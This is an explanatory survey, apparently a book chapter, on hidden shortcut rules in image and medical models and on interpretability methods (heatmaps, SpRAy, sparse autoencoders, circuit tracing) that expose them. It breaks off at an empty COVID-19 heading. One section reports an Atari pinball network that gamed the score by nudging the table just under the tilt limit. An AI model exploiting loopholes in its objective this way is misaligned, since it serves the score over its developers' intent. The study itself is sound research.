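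Even a good heatmap shows only where the evidence is, not what it is. A bright patch over an aircraft's wing could reflect the wing's shape or the airline's markings. Sharma (2026) points out this limitation in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. A rule based on overall brightness, like the one in the tank story, would be even harder to recognise because every pixel would contribute a little.

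### The horse tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs that recognise 20 kinds of object, from aeroplanes to sofas. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected two such programs. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older type of program that does not use a neural network. It measures patterns of edges across the picture, summarises them in a long list of numbers (the Fisher vector) and bases its answer on a weighted sum of those numbers. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and then on PASCAL pictures.

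Both programs recognised horses well. The usual score for this collection is average precision, which reaches 100% when a model ranks every picture of a horse above every picture without one. On horses, the older program, a Fisher-vector classifier, scored 80.45% and the deep network scored 81.60%. Over all 20 kinds of object, the classifier scored 59.99% and the network 72.12%, which made horses look like one of the classifier's strengths.

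The heatmaps for the deep network showed relevance on the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher-vector classifier showed most of it in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a small copyright tag. Those pictures come from a single online collection of horse photographs. Apparently no one had noticed the tag until 2015, when Bach and colleagues reported it in *Analyzing Classifiers* after looking at heatmaps of the same two models.

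The difference between the heatmaps was not enough to prove the point, partly because the researchers had used different propagation rules for the two models, so they edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier classified it as a horse. These were individual examples, but Lapuschkin and colleagues report in their supplementary material that, across the test pictures, the Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

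The Fisher-vector classifier was the model that relied on the tag, which is missing from about four fifths of the horse pictures. A common retelling wrongly attributes this to the deep network. An anonymous set of study notes called *clever hans effect*, for example, describes a network that uses a watermark in the corner of every horse photo.

Other deep networks may well have learned to use the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes VGG16, a network of a different design trained on the same collection, whose heatmap for one horse picture gave the tag high relevance. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that heatmaps also picked out the tag for a deep model that had learned to tell PASCAL's horses from ImageNet pictures.

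Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why their own deep network ignored the tag. The Fisher-vector program divides each picture into areas and describes each area with its own set of numbers, which makes it easy to put a heavy weight on one corner. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet what zebras and sorrel horses look like, so a tag that most horse pictures lack would have helped it little. Both reasons are plausible, but testing them would require retraining the network without ImageNet.

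### Clustering the heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a rule that affects only some pictures is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts many heatmaps into groups so that a person has to look at only a few from each group.

The software first computes a heatmap for every picture of one class, such as horses. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, a 20 × 20 grid in this study, and links each one to the few others most like it. If a model uses the same cue in the same place in many pictures, their heatmaps will mostly link to one another and form a cluster.

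To count the clusters, the software writes the links as a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. It then computes L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix that lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For instance, if four heatmaps form two linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. A single link between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and formally there is now only one group. Real clusters usually have a few such links between them, so researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump. (The study used a rescaled version of L so that it could compare classes of different sizes.)

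For the Fisher-vector classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on the wooden hurdles at riding competitions. In the other two it lay on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other, presumably because squeezing them into the same square grid puts the tag in different places. Neither the photographs themselves nor the deep network's heatmaps separated in this way, so the groups reflected how the older classifier made its decisions, not just which pictures looked alike. The software does not identify what the relevant regions show, so a person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether it makes sense.

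Using SpRAy, the team made a new discovery about aeroplanes, this time in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers' software had shrunk each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels, then filled the empty strips by copying the outermost pixels. For an aeroplane photographed against the sky, this produces smooth blue bands above and below the picture. One small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps had most of its relevance along the top and bottom edges. The team had missed this when they earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

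They then tried five other ways of making the pictures square: mirroring the edge of the picture, cropping it, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the network's "aeroplane" score for pictures of aeroplanes. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least.

The team also tried the same changes on pictures without aeroplanes, and the sky-blue bands raised the "aeroplane" score. The drop with noise could mean that noise disturbs the network, but a general disturbance would not explain this rise. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, whose bands are at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, whose bands are at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where the relevance was mainly at the top and bottom.

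The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, but Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that it did not depend mainly on this cue. Its average precision for aeroplanes was 88.08%. The researchers still expect that a camera pointed at the sky could cause many false alarms.

SpRAy works best on rules that produce the same pattern in many heatmaps. A cue that affects only three pictures will not form a cluster. A cue whose position varies from picture to picture will not form one either, unless the software allows for shifts when comparing heatmaps, as a later version does.

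### Reading the units inside

Heatmaps show little about the layers between the pixels and the answer. The most direct way to study a unit in those layers is to run thousands of pictures through the network, record the unit's activity for each and look at the pictures that activate it most. If they all show wheels, the unit may detect wheels. Researchers can also start from random pixels and adjust them step by step to increase the unit's activity, which produces an artificial picture of what it responds to.

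The same approach works on language models, with passages of text instead of pictures. These models have far too many neurons for people to study one by one, so researchers often have another language model write the descriptions. *ADAG* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The describing model receives a list of passages, with double curly brackets around the words that excited the neuron, and a reminder that the neuron's activity cannot depend on later words. A second prompt has the model describe which continuations the neuron makes more likely. The top examples can make a neuron look simpler than it is, because one that responds most strongly to wheels may respond a little less strongly to something unrelated.

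Researchers who already have a concept in mind can search for units that match it. One method, Network Dissection, compares each unit's activity with labelled objects, parts, textures and materials. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) used a simpler comparison to look for watermark detectors. They printed random strings of characters on 998 ImageNet pictures and used AUC to measure how well each unit's activity separated the marked copies from the originals. An AUC near 1 means the mark raises the unit's activity, and an AUC near 0 means the mark lowers it. Nearly all of the 20 networks they tested had output units sensitive to Chinese characters.

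A concept may also involve many units at once. To find it, a researcher collects pictures with the concept, such as stripes, and pictures without it, and records the activity of a whole layer for each picture as a list of numbers. A simple classifier then finds the direction v that best separates the two sets. The researcher can now ask whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". If h is the layer's activity for one picture and f(h) the resulting score, the answer is the slope

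∇f(h) · v

TCAV, the best-known version of this method, calculates the share of a class's pictures for which the slope is positive. Like sensitivity analysis, it measures the effect of a small change.

Matching units to concepts and computing concept directions both require someone to first name the concept and find examples of it, so these methods are useful for checking a suspicion. A researcher who had already noticed the horse tag could build a "tag" direction in an afternoon, but nobody would have thought to build one before that. Sharma makes the same objection and adds that the important cues may be specific to one dataset and hard to list in advance.

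### Why one neuron often has several meanings

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This makes hidden rules harder to find, because switching off such a neuron removes both responses at once, and the pictures that activate it most strongly may show only one of the things it responds to.

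The usual explanation for neurons with no single meaning is superposition. Data contain more useful features than a layer has neurons, and training can fit them in by representing each feature as a pattern across several neurons. Three features can share two neurons if their patterns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's activity then changes with all three features. To read off the first feature, the next layer multiplies the activity of the two neurons by 1 and 0 and adds the results. This gives 1 when only the first feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is, and a unit that turns negative sums into 0 removes that error. If the first and second features appear together, the reading falls to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only when few features are active at the same time.

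Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are rare and uncorrelated. Shortcuts don't fit these settings because the cue and the evidence it replaces tend to appear together.

A neuron can also respond to several features for reasons other than crowding. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three, the simplest being that the features do not line up with the neurons. For example, two features with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) across two neurons do not interfere with each other, but each neuron responds to both.

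### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the mixed features. Sharma used one on an image network that identified 70 families of aircraft with an accuracy of 92.2%. Near its end, the aircraft network divides each picture into a grid of 49 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns those 768 numbers, x, into 8,192 new ones, z, and then tries to reconstruct the original from them:

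z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU means that negative results become 0. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(mean squared difference between x̂ and x) + 0.01 × (mean size of the numbers in z)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each patch with only a few of its 8,192 features. If the aircraft network represents landing gear as a pattern across many neurons, giving that pattern its own feature is an efficient way to satisfy both terms. The reconstruction preserved 99.8% of the variation in the original numbers.

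Sharma then collected the 50 patches that most strongly activated each feature. One feature responded mainly to the windows of airliners and another to the struts between the wings of biplanes. Others were still mixed, including one that responded mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and whose strongest examples all came from Boeing 737s.

The main advantage of this method for finding unsuspected rules is that nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. If the network had learned to recognise a watermark or a particular airport, that might have appeared in the list next to the landing gear, but someone would have had to look at it. Sharma inspected the 100 features with the strongest top examples, about 1% of the total, and picked eight for further tests, all related to recognisable aircraft parts. Someone looking for shortcuts would be more interested in features that match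 nothing on the aircraft.

### Tracing a circuit

Researchers use circuit tracing to study how a network uses its features, which a list of features doesn't show. The method applies attribution to internal units as well as inputs. The software starts from one output, estimates how much each neuron or feature contributed to it, and then does the same for the units that fed into those. Researchers keep only the strongest links, which form a diagram of the path from input to output, called a circuit.

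*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in a language model. In one task, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. If the city is Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. The team found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activity. This method could help researchers find hidden rules because a circuit could show that an answer depends on the wrong thing, such as the style of a question instead of its content.

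The researchers used ordinary neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features and found that the neurons gave an equally sparse description. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether the model matched verbs to their subjects. This weakens the case against reading neurons directly, at least in groups, but it does not show that each neuron has one meaning.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports even smaller groups in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers used software to look for neurons that were repeatedly influential together across ten million prompts. One group of only six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". To test this group, the researchers measured how far the probabilities for the next word moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0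 if nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, a very large change. Keeping them and four neurons that are always active, while removing all the other neurons of the same type in those six layers, gave only 0.053. This suggests that, on these prompts, the six neurons were necessary for the behavior and that adding the four always-active neurons made them nearly sufficient.

A circuit usually explains a network's behavior on one kind of prompt. To find a harmful rule this way, a researcher has to trace a prompt that activates the rule, but a researcher who doesn't suspect the rule exists won't know which prompt to trace.

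### From suspicion to finding

Most of these methods begin by showing what a model's activity correlates with, which can be misleading. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that both their deep network and the Fisher-vector classifier recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. Those scores alone suggested that both models used the hurdles, but the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump were apparently easy for it to recognise, and such pictures also contain hurdles. Erasing the hurdles would have been a more direct test.

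If the classifier relies on the tag, removing the tag from a horse picture should lower the "horse" score, and adding it to a car picture should raise it. It is important to try both, because removal alone can miss the shortcut. Suppose a network labels a picture "horse" whenever it detects either a horse or a tag. Removing the tag from a horse picture would change nothing, because the horse is still there, but pasting the tag onto a car would reveal the shortcut. The pasting test that Lapuschkin and colleagues describe used the Fisher-vector classifier, so the evidence that their deep network did not rely on the tag is good but less complete.

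The edit can also change the answer. A grey rectangle over the tag introduces sharp edges of a kind that may never have appeared in the network's training data. To reduce this problem, Sharma blurred patches instead, and also blurred a random patch of the same picture for comparison. Inside the network, Sharma set one autoencoder feature to zero and compared the result with setting a random feature to zero. Sharma also passed the activity through the autoencoder without changing any features, because the autoencoder copies the activity imperfectly and this alone could alter the answer. Without such comparisons, a fall in the score might show only that the researcher had damaged the picture or the network.

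Researchers can confirm a suspected hidden rule only by showing that an ablation or an edited input changes the output as predicted. Such tests confirmed that the Fisher-vector classifier used the horse tag and that the deep network used the padding. The asthma rule in Caruana's neural network remains a suspicion because Caruana's team reported no such test in its papers.

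## What has been found in models trained on photographs, factory images and games?

The horse tag and the aeroplane padding came from a collection with 20 kinds of object. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training pictures each. A network trained on it could learn far more hidden rules, and researchers can count how many classes those rules affect. The first studies of ImageNet networks looked for single examples.

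### Predicting mistakes from features

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by researchers at Google and OpenAI, maps the features of InceptionV1, the network that won ImageNet's 2014 classification contest. The researchers ran a million training pictures through the network and recorded a layer's activity at one random position in each. Software placed similar records close together on a flat map, divided the map into a grid and averaged the records in each cell. The researchers then generated an artificial picture for each cell to show what its average activity represented, and estimated how much that activity, h, supported each class using h · ∇f(h), where f is the class score.

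An activation atlas for a single class lets a person look for features that don't belong there. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes one that shows how the network tells woks from frying pans. Most of the differences made sense, since woks are rounder and deeper, but the network also treated noodles as evidence for a wok. The researchers tested this by adding noodles to a corner of the picture, which fooled the network 45% of the time.

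Other patches designed from the atlases succeeded up to 93% of the time, and adding a baseball could change the network's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Baseballs and sharks rarely appear in the same photograph, so the network probably didn't learn this mistake from seeing them together. OpenAI attributes the success of many of the more effective patches to detectors that the network uses for several purposes at once. Using noodles to recognise a wok is closer to a landmine, because noodles presumably do appear with woks in the data, so the rule would improve the test score.

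Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made similar predictions from single neurons. Their network, a ResNet-18, had learned to recognise scenes from a collection called Places365, not from ImageNet. They extended Network Dissection by letting software describe each neuron with up to ten labelled concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The software scored each description by its overlap with the neuron's activity:

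overlap = (pixels where both are present) / (pixels where at least one is present)

The average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, so even the longer descriptions left most of the activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas checked 128 neurons by hand and found that 40 responded to at least some unrelated things.

The descriptions were still good enough to predict some mistakes. A neuron that supported the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto", as it did in several other networks trained on the same scenes. A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The igloo did not have this effect across the other networks. The water rule therefore probably comes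 from the training pictures, while the igloo rule seems to have arisen by chance in one network. Both examples were hand-picked, so they show that such rules exist but not how common they are.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, asked how little of a picture a network needs. They looked for a small set of pixels S such that

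f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, f is the network's confidence in its original answer, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The software starts with the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. Each picture has only 1,024 pixels, so 5% of it is about 51 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of three types of network on the test set.

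| | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| The 5% of pixels chosen by the software | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| A random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New networks trained and tested only on chosen pixels | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |

The networks were slightly more confident about the chosen pixels than about the whole pictures. Four people who tried to classify 100 pictures showing only the chosen pixels got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

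Carter and colleagues take the last row of the table to mean that the dataset itself contains patterns that people can't see but that predict the label. That may be true, but the software chose the pixels using a network that already classified nearly every picture correctly, so the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class. A new network could learn the class from which pixels were chosen, without using any pattern that ordinary networks rely on. One result is consistent with this. A ResNet18 got 94.8% right on the pixels chosen for it, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% right on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude instead that different networks learn different patterns. Either way, the pixels that are enough for a network to classify a picture are not necessarily the ones it uses when it has the whole picture.

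The result with 95% of the picture removed applies only to CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the team tested Inception v3, which has an accuracy of 77.5%, using a faster search that masks many pixels at a time. On average, about 9% of a picture was enough for 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the borders, away from the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A person can recognise and test these cues, unlike the scattered dots in CIFAR-10.

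### Counting the rules in ImageNet

To find out how common such cues are, researchers have to go through the classes systematically and have people judge what they find. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, began with a ResNet-50 network that had undergone adversarial training. In this training, software makes small changes to each picture that are designed to fool the network, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway. This usually lowers accuracy, but it makes the network's neurons easier to interpret.

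The layer just before the answer has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked them for each class by

importance = (neuron's average activity on pictures the network puts in the class) × (weight from the neuron to the class)

and kept the top five. For each of these, five crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more. The workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose one of the last two, the feature counted as spurious.

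The first survey covered 232 classes, which Singla and Feizi picked because various models did especially well or badly on them. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) added the other 768. In 15 of the 1,000 classes, all five features were spurious.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard. They call a cue harmful only if it can trigger the class by itself, with no object of that class in the picture. They also inspected combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each class, they multiplied the activity of all 2,048 neurons by their weights for that class and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the results varied most between training pictures. This turns the class score into a sum, somewhat like Caruana's additive models:

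class score = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

Each α is the contribution of one direction to the score for picture x. For hummingbirds, one direction corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in only about 15% of the training pictures. Looking only at the top five neurons did not reveal the feeders, because those neurons all responded to similar pictures.

For each of the 128 strongest directions, software started from plain grey and generated a picture that increased α. The researchers kept the ten directions whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. For each of these, a machine-learning researcher looked at the generated picture, five training pictures and their heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. The researcher flagged 337 directions as suspect, and a second person checked them and removed 15.

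| | Singla and Feizi | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232, not random | all 1,000 | all 1,000 |
| Features judged | 1,160 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Judged spurious | 160 (14%) | 630 (13%) | 322 (3%) |
| Classes with at least one | 93 (40%) | 357 (36%) | 233 (23%) |
| Standard | not part of the object | not part of the object | cue seems enough to trigger the class |

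The middle column includes the results from the first. The stricter standard explains part of the difference between the surveys, but the surveys also used different networks and chose features differently.

The 36% is not the share of classes with a hidden harmful rule, because a spurious cue can be reasonable evidence. Singla and colleagues give the example of a flame, which is not part of a matchstick but suggests that one is present, especially if it is so bright that it hides the stick. They also report that adversarial training makes this type of network more sensitive to spurious cues. Both surveys began with networks trained this way, so they may have found cues that matter less in ordinary networks. But they examined only five or ten features per class, and Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so a longer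 search would probably have found more.

Singla and Feizi tested a normally trained ResNet-50 by adding noise to the regions that the heatmaps highlighted. The noise was mild enough that a person could still see everything in the picture. Without noise, the network recognised 95.4% of the pictures they used for "drake", the male duck. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object. These results show that disturbing the water hurts the network's performance on ducks, but not that the network would classify an empty pond as a drake.

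Neuhaus and colleagues tested that directly with real photographs. They searched a separate collection of nine million pictures for those that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They labelled feeders as hummingbirds even when there were bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A jet of water could make them label a fountain as a fireboat. The pictures had not been edited, so pasted edges or grey rectangles could not explain the errors.

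The team chose these photographs because the networks got them wrong, so the photographs show that the rule exists but not how often it causes mistakes. To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that the cue was present and the object absent, and at least two of the four networks had to make the mistake. The team then used AUC to measure how well a network's confidence separates these photographs from real test pictures of the class.

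| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | two billion web pictures, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

A picture with only the cue outscores a picture with the actual object in about 9% of comparisons for the ViT-L/14 CLIP network, and in about 20% for the ConvNeXt-L trained only on the usual ImageNet. The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it is trained to tell these apart from hummingbirds and koalas. That probably explains some of the improvement. Even after this training, flagpoles remained difficult, with a US flag as the cue, as did bookshops, with an ordinary shopfront as the cue.

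### Trucks and fish

CLIP, one of the networks in the table above, first learned from pictures and captions on the internet, without a fixed list of classes. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes this list similar to one computed from the picture's caption. Developers often leave such a network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, so a hidden rule in the network can end up in every product built on it.

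Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, inspected CLIP together with two networks that learn from pictures alone, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. None of the three outputs a class that a heatmap could explain, so the researchers explained similarity instead. The similarity of pictures x and x′ is

Φ₁(x)Φ₁(x′) + Φ₂(x)Φ₂(x′) + …

where each Φ is one number in the list for that picture. Their method, BiLRP, traces each number back to the pixels of both pictures with relevance propagation and multiplies the results. This gives a score for every pair of patches, one from each picture.

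Much of the similarity between CLIP's representations of two garbage truck pictures came from a text logo in the lower left corner of both. For SimCLR and BarlowTwins, it came from the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each network's representations to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and tested it again after adding the logo to every picture. A classifier that relies on the logo to recognise garbage trucks should then mistake other trucks for garbage trucks. The accuracy of the classifier trained on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while no other classifier lost more than 0.6 points.

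CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins all matched pictures of fish mostly by the people in them rather than the fish. CLIP relied on faces in particular. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the training tasks. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise two random crops as coming from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough for that. CLIP learns to match pictures to their captions, and faces help it do so.

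The second test used 16 kinds of fish. It kept only the pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, so that the presence of a person alone no longer helped to classify the fish.

| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
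| Ordinary network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed only the logo. Pictures with people may be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller or partly hidden fish, and the ordinary network also lost two points on them. BarlowTwins lost 7.5, which is hard to explain that way, but CLIP's loss of 2.7 is barely larger than the ordinary network's. The heatmaps suggest that CLIP represents these pictures by their faces, but this test does little to confirm that it harms the classification of fish. (Kauffmann and colleagues also found that a medical version of CLIP matched chest X-rays by the text printed on them.)

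### Factory images

The same study includes a model for detecting manufacturing defects. Defects are rare and varied, so developers usually train such models only on pictures of good products, then use them to flag new pictures that differ too much. Kauffmann and colleagues used MVTec-AD, a standard image collection covering 15 kinds of products and materials, such as bottles, pills and wood.

Their main example, D2Neighbors, is not a neural network. It stores the good pictures u₁, u₂ and so on, and gives a new picture x the score

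softmin ‖x − uⱼ‖²

This is roughly the squared difference, pixel by pixel, between x and the most similar stored pictures. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports a defect. On the five kinds of product where this worked best, the average F1 score was 0.92. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects that the detector catches, and 1 is perfect.)

The heatmaps mostly highlighted the actual defects, but part of the score came from the background. The team then split the explanation by frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail, and found that the background contributed mostly through variation between neighbouring pixels.

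The researchers tested this by changing how the photographs were shrunk. The original software kept some pixels and discarded the rest, which preserves grain. They switched to a better method that smooths neighbouring pixels together, as a factory might do in a routine software update. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. The smoothing had removed the fine variation that was adding to every picture's score, so many defective products now fell below the threshold.

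Setting a new threshold might recover some of this loss. But PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares neural network features instead of raw pixels, also had its score fall from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change, so the problem is not limited to very simple models.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined neural networks on these products. MVTec-AD includes outlines of the defects, so the team could calculate how well each heatmap matched the real defect and subtract this from the detection score. One network had an AUC of 0.92 for faulty zippers, but the match between its heatmaps and the defects averaged about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, it responded to the edge between the fabric and the white background instead of the gap in the zipper. This comparison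 is a good way to find networks that may be relying on the wrong features, but a poor match could also come from a poor heatmap, so the resizing experiment is more convincing.

### The pinball network

Hidden rules in game-playing networks tend to be loopholes in the scoring. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected a network that scored far higher than human players usually do at the Atari game Pinball. Heatmaps of the screen areas relevant to its decisions highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the two levers players normally use to hit the ball.

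The researchers then looked at the games themselves. The network never needed the flippers, because it moved the ball by nudging the whole table. It first steered the ball over a switch four times to turn on a score multiplier. It then nudged the ball back and forth over another scoring switch indefinitely. Pinball machines have a tilt mechanism that penalizes too much nudging, but the network had learned to stay just below the game's limit.

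The heatmaps led to the discovery, but the recorded games are better evidence, and anyone who had watched them could have found the trick without looking inside the network. An unusual heatmap also does not prove that a network is exploiting a loophole. In Breakout, the same team saw relevance shift during training from the ball and paddle to the corners of the wall, where the network had learned to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the bricks, as good human players do.

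As with the asthma rule, whether the pinball strategy counts as harmful depends on the intended use. Nudging is a sensible way to get points in the Atari game, but on a real table a few hard shoves would trigger the tilt mechanism and end play on that ball.

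## What has been found in models trained on medical scans and recordings?

Medical images often contain marks much like the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Technicians put metal letters on X-rays to tell left from right, scanner software prints text in the corners, and dermatologists draw on the skin before they photograph it. Sick and healthy patients often go to different hospitals, wards and machines, so these marks can predict disease.

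### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network that reads chest X-rays still works at a hospital whose X-rays it was not trained on. The data included 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

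A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It could score higher on the combined set because identifying the hospital helps to rank patients when the two groups are mixed.

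A short calculation shows how much it helps. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. If a share p of the pneumonia cases comes from Mount Sinai and a share q of the other X-rays comes from NIH, then

AUC = (p + q) / 2

with ties counted as half. Here p is about 0.91 and q about 0.80, which gives roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a model of this kind, which never looks at a lung.

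To test whether a network can recognise the hospital from an X-ray, researchers trained a second network to do it. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner, but covering the token would not have hidden which hospital the image came from. In an average NIH image, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

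The heatmaps highlighting the metal token came from the network that Zech and colleagues used to identify hospitals, but later accounts often link the token to their pneumonia detector. For example, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) credits them with demonstrating "token-level shortcutting in pneumonia classifiers". The evidence about the pneumonia detector comes from an experiment in which the team retrained it on five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

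| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network performed better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of disease, which is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a cue. The drop in performance on X-rays from Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of them showed pneumonia and the error margins are nearly 0.1 in each direction. In this case, testing on outside data exposed the problem, retraining confirmed the cause, and inspecting the network helped explain how it could recognise a hospital.

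Training and testing at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. In test images from Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed.

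### COVID-19 detectors

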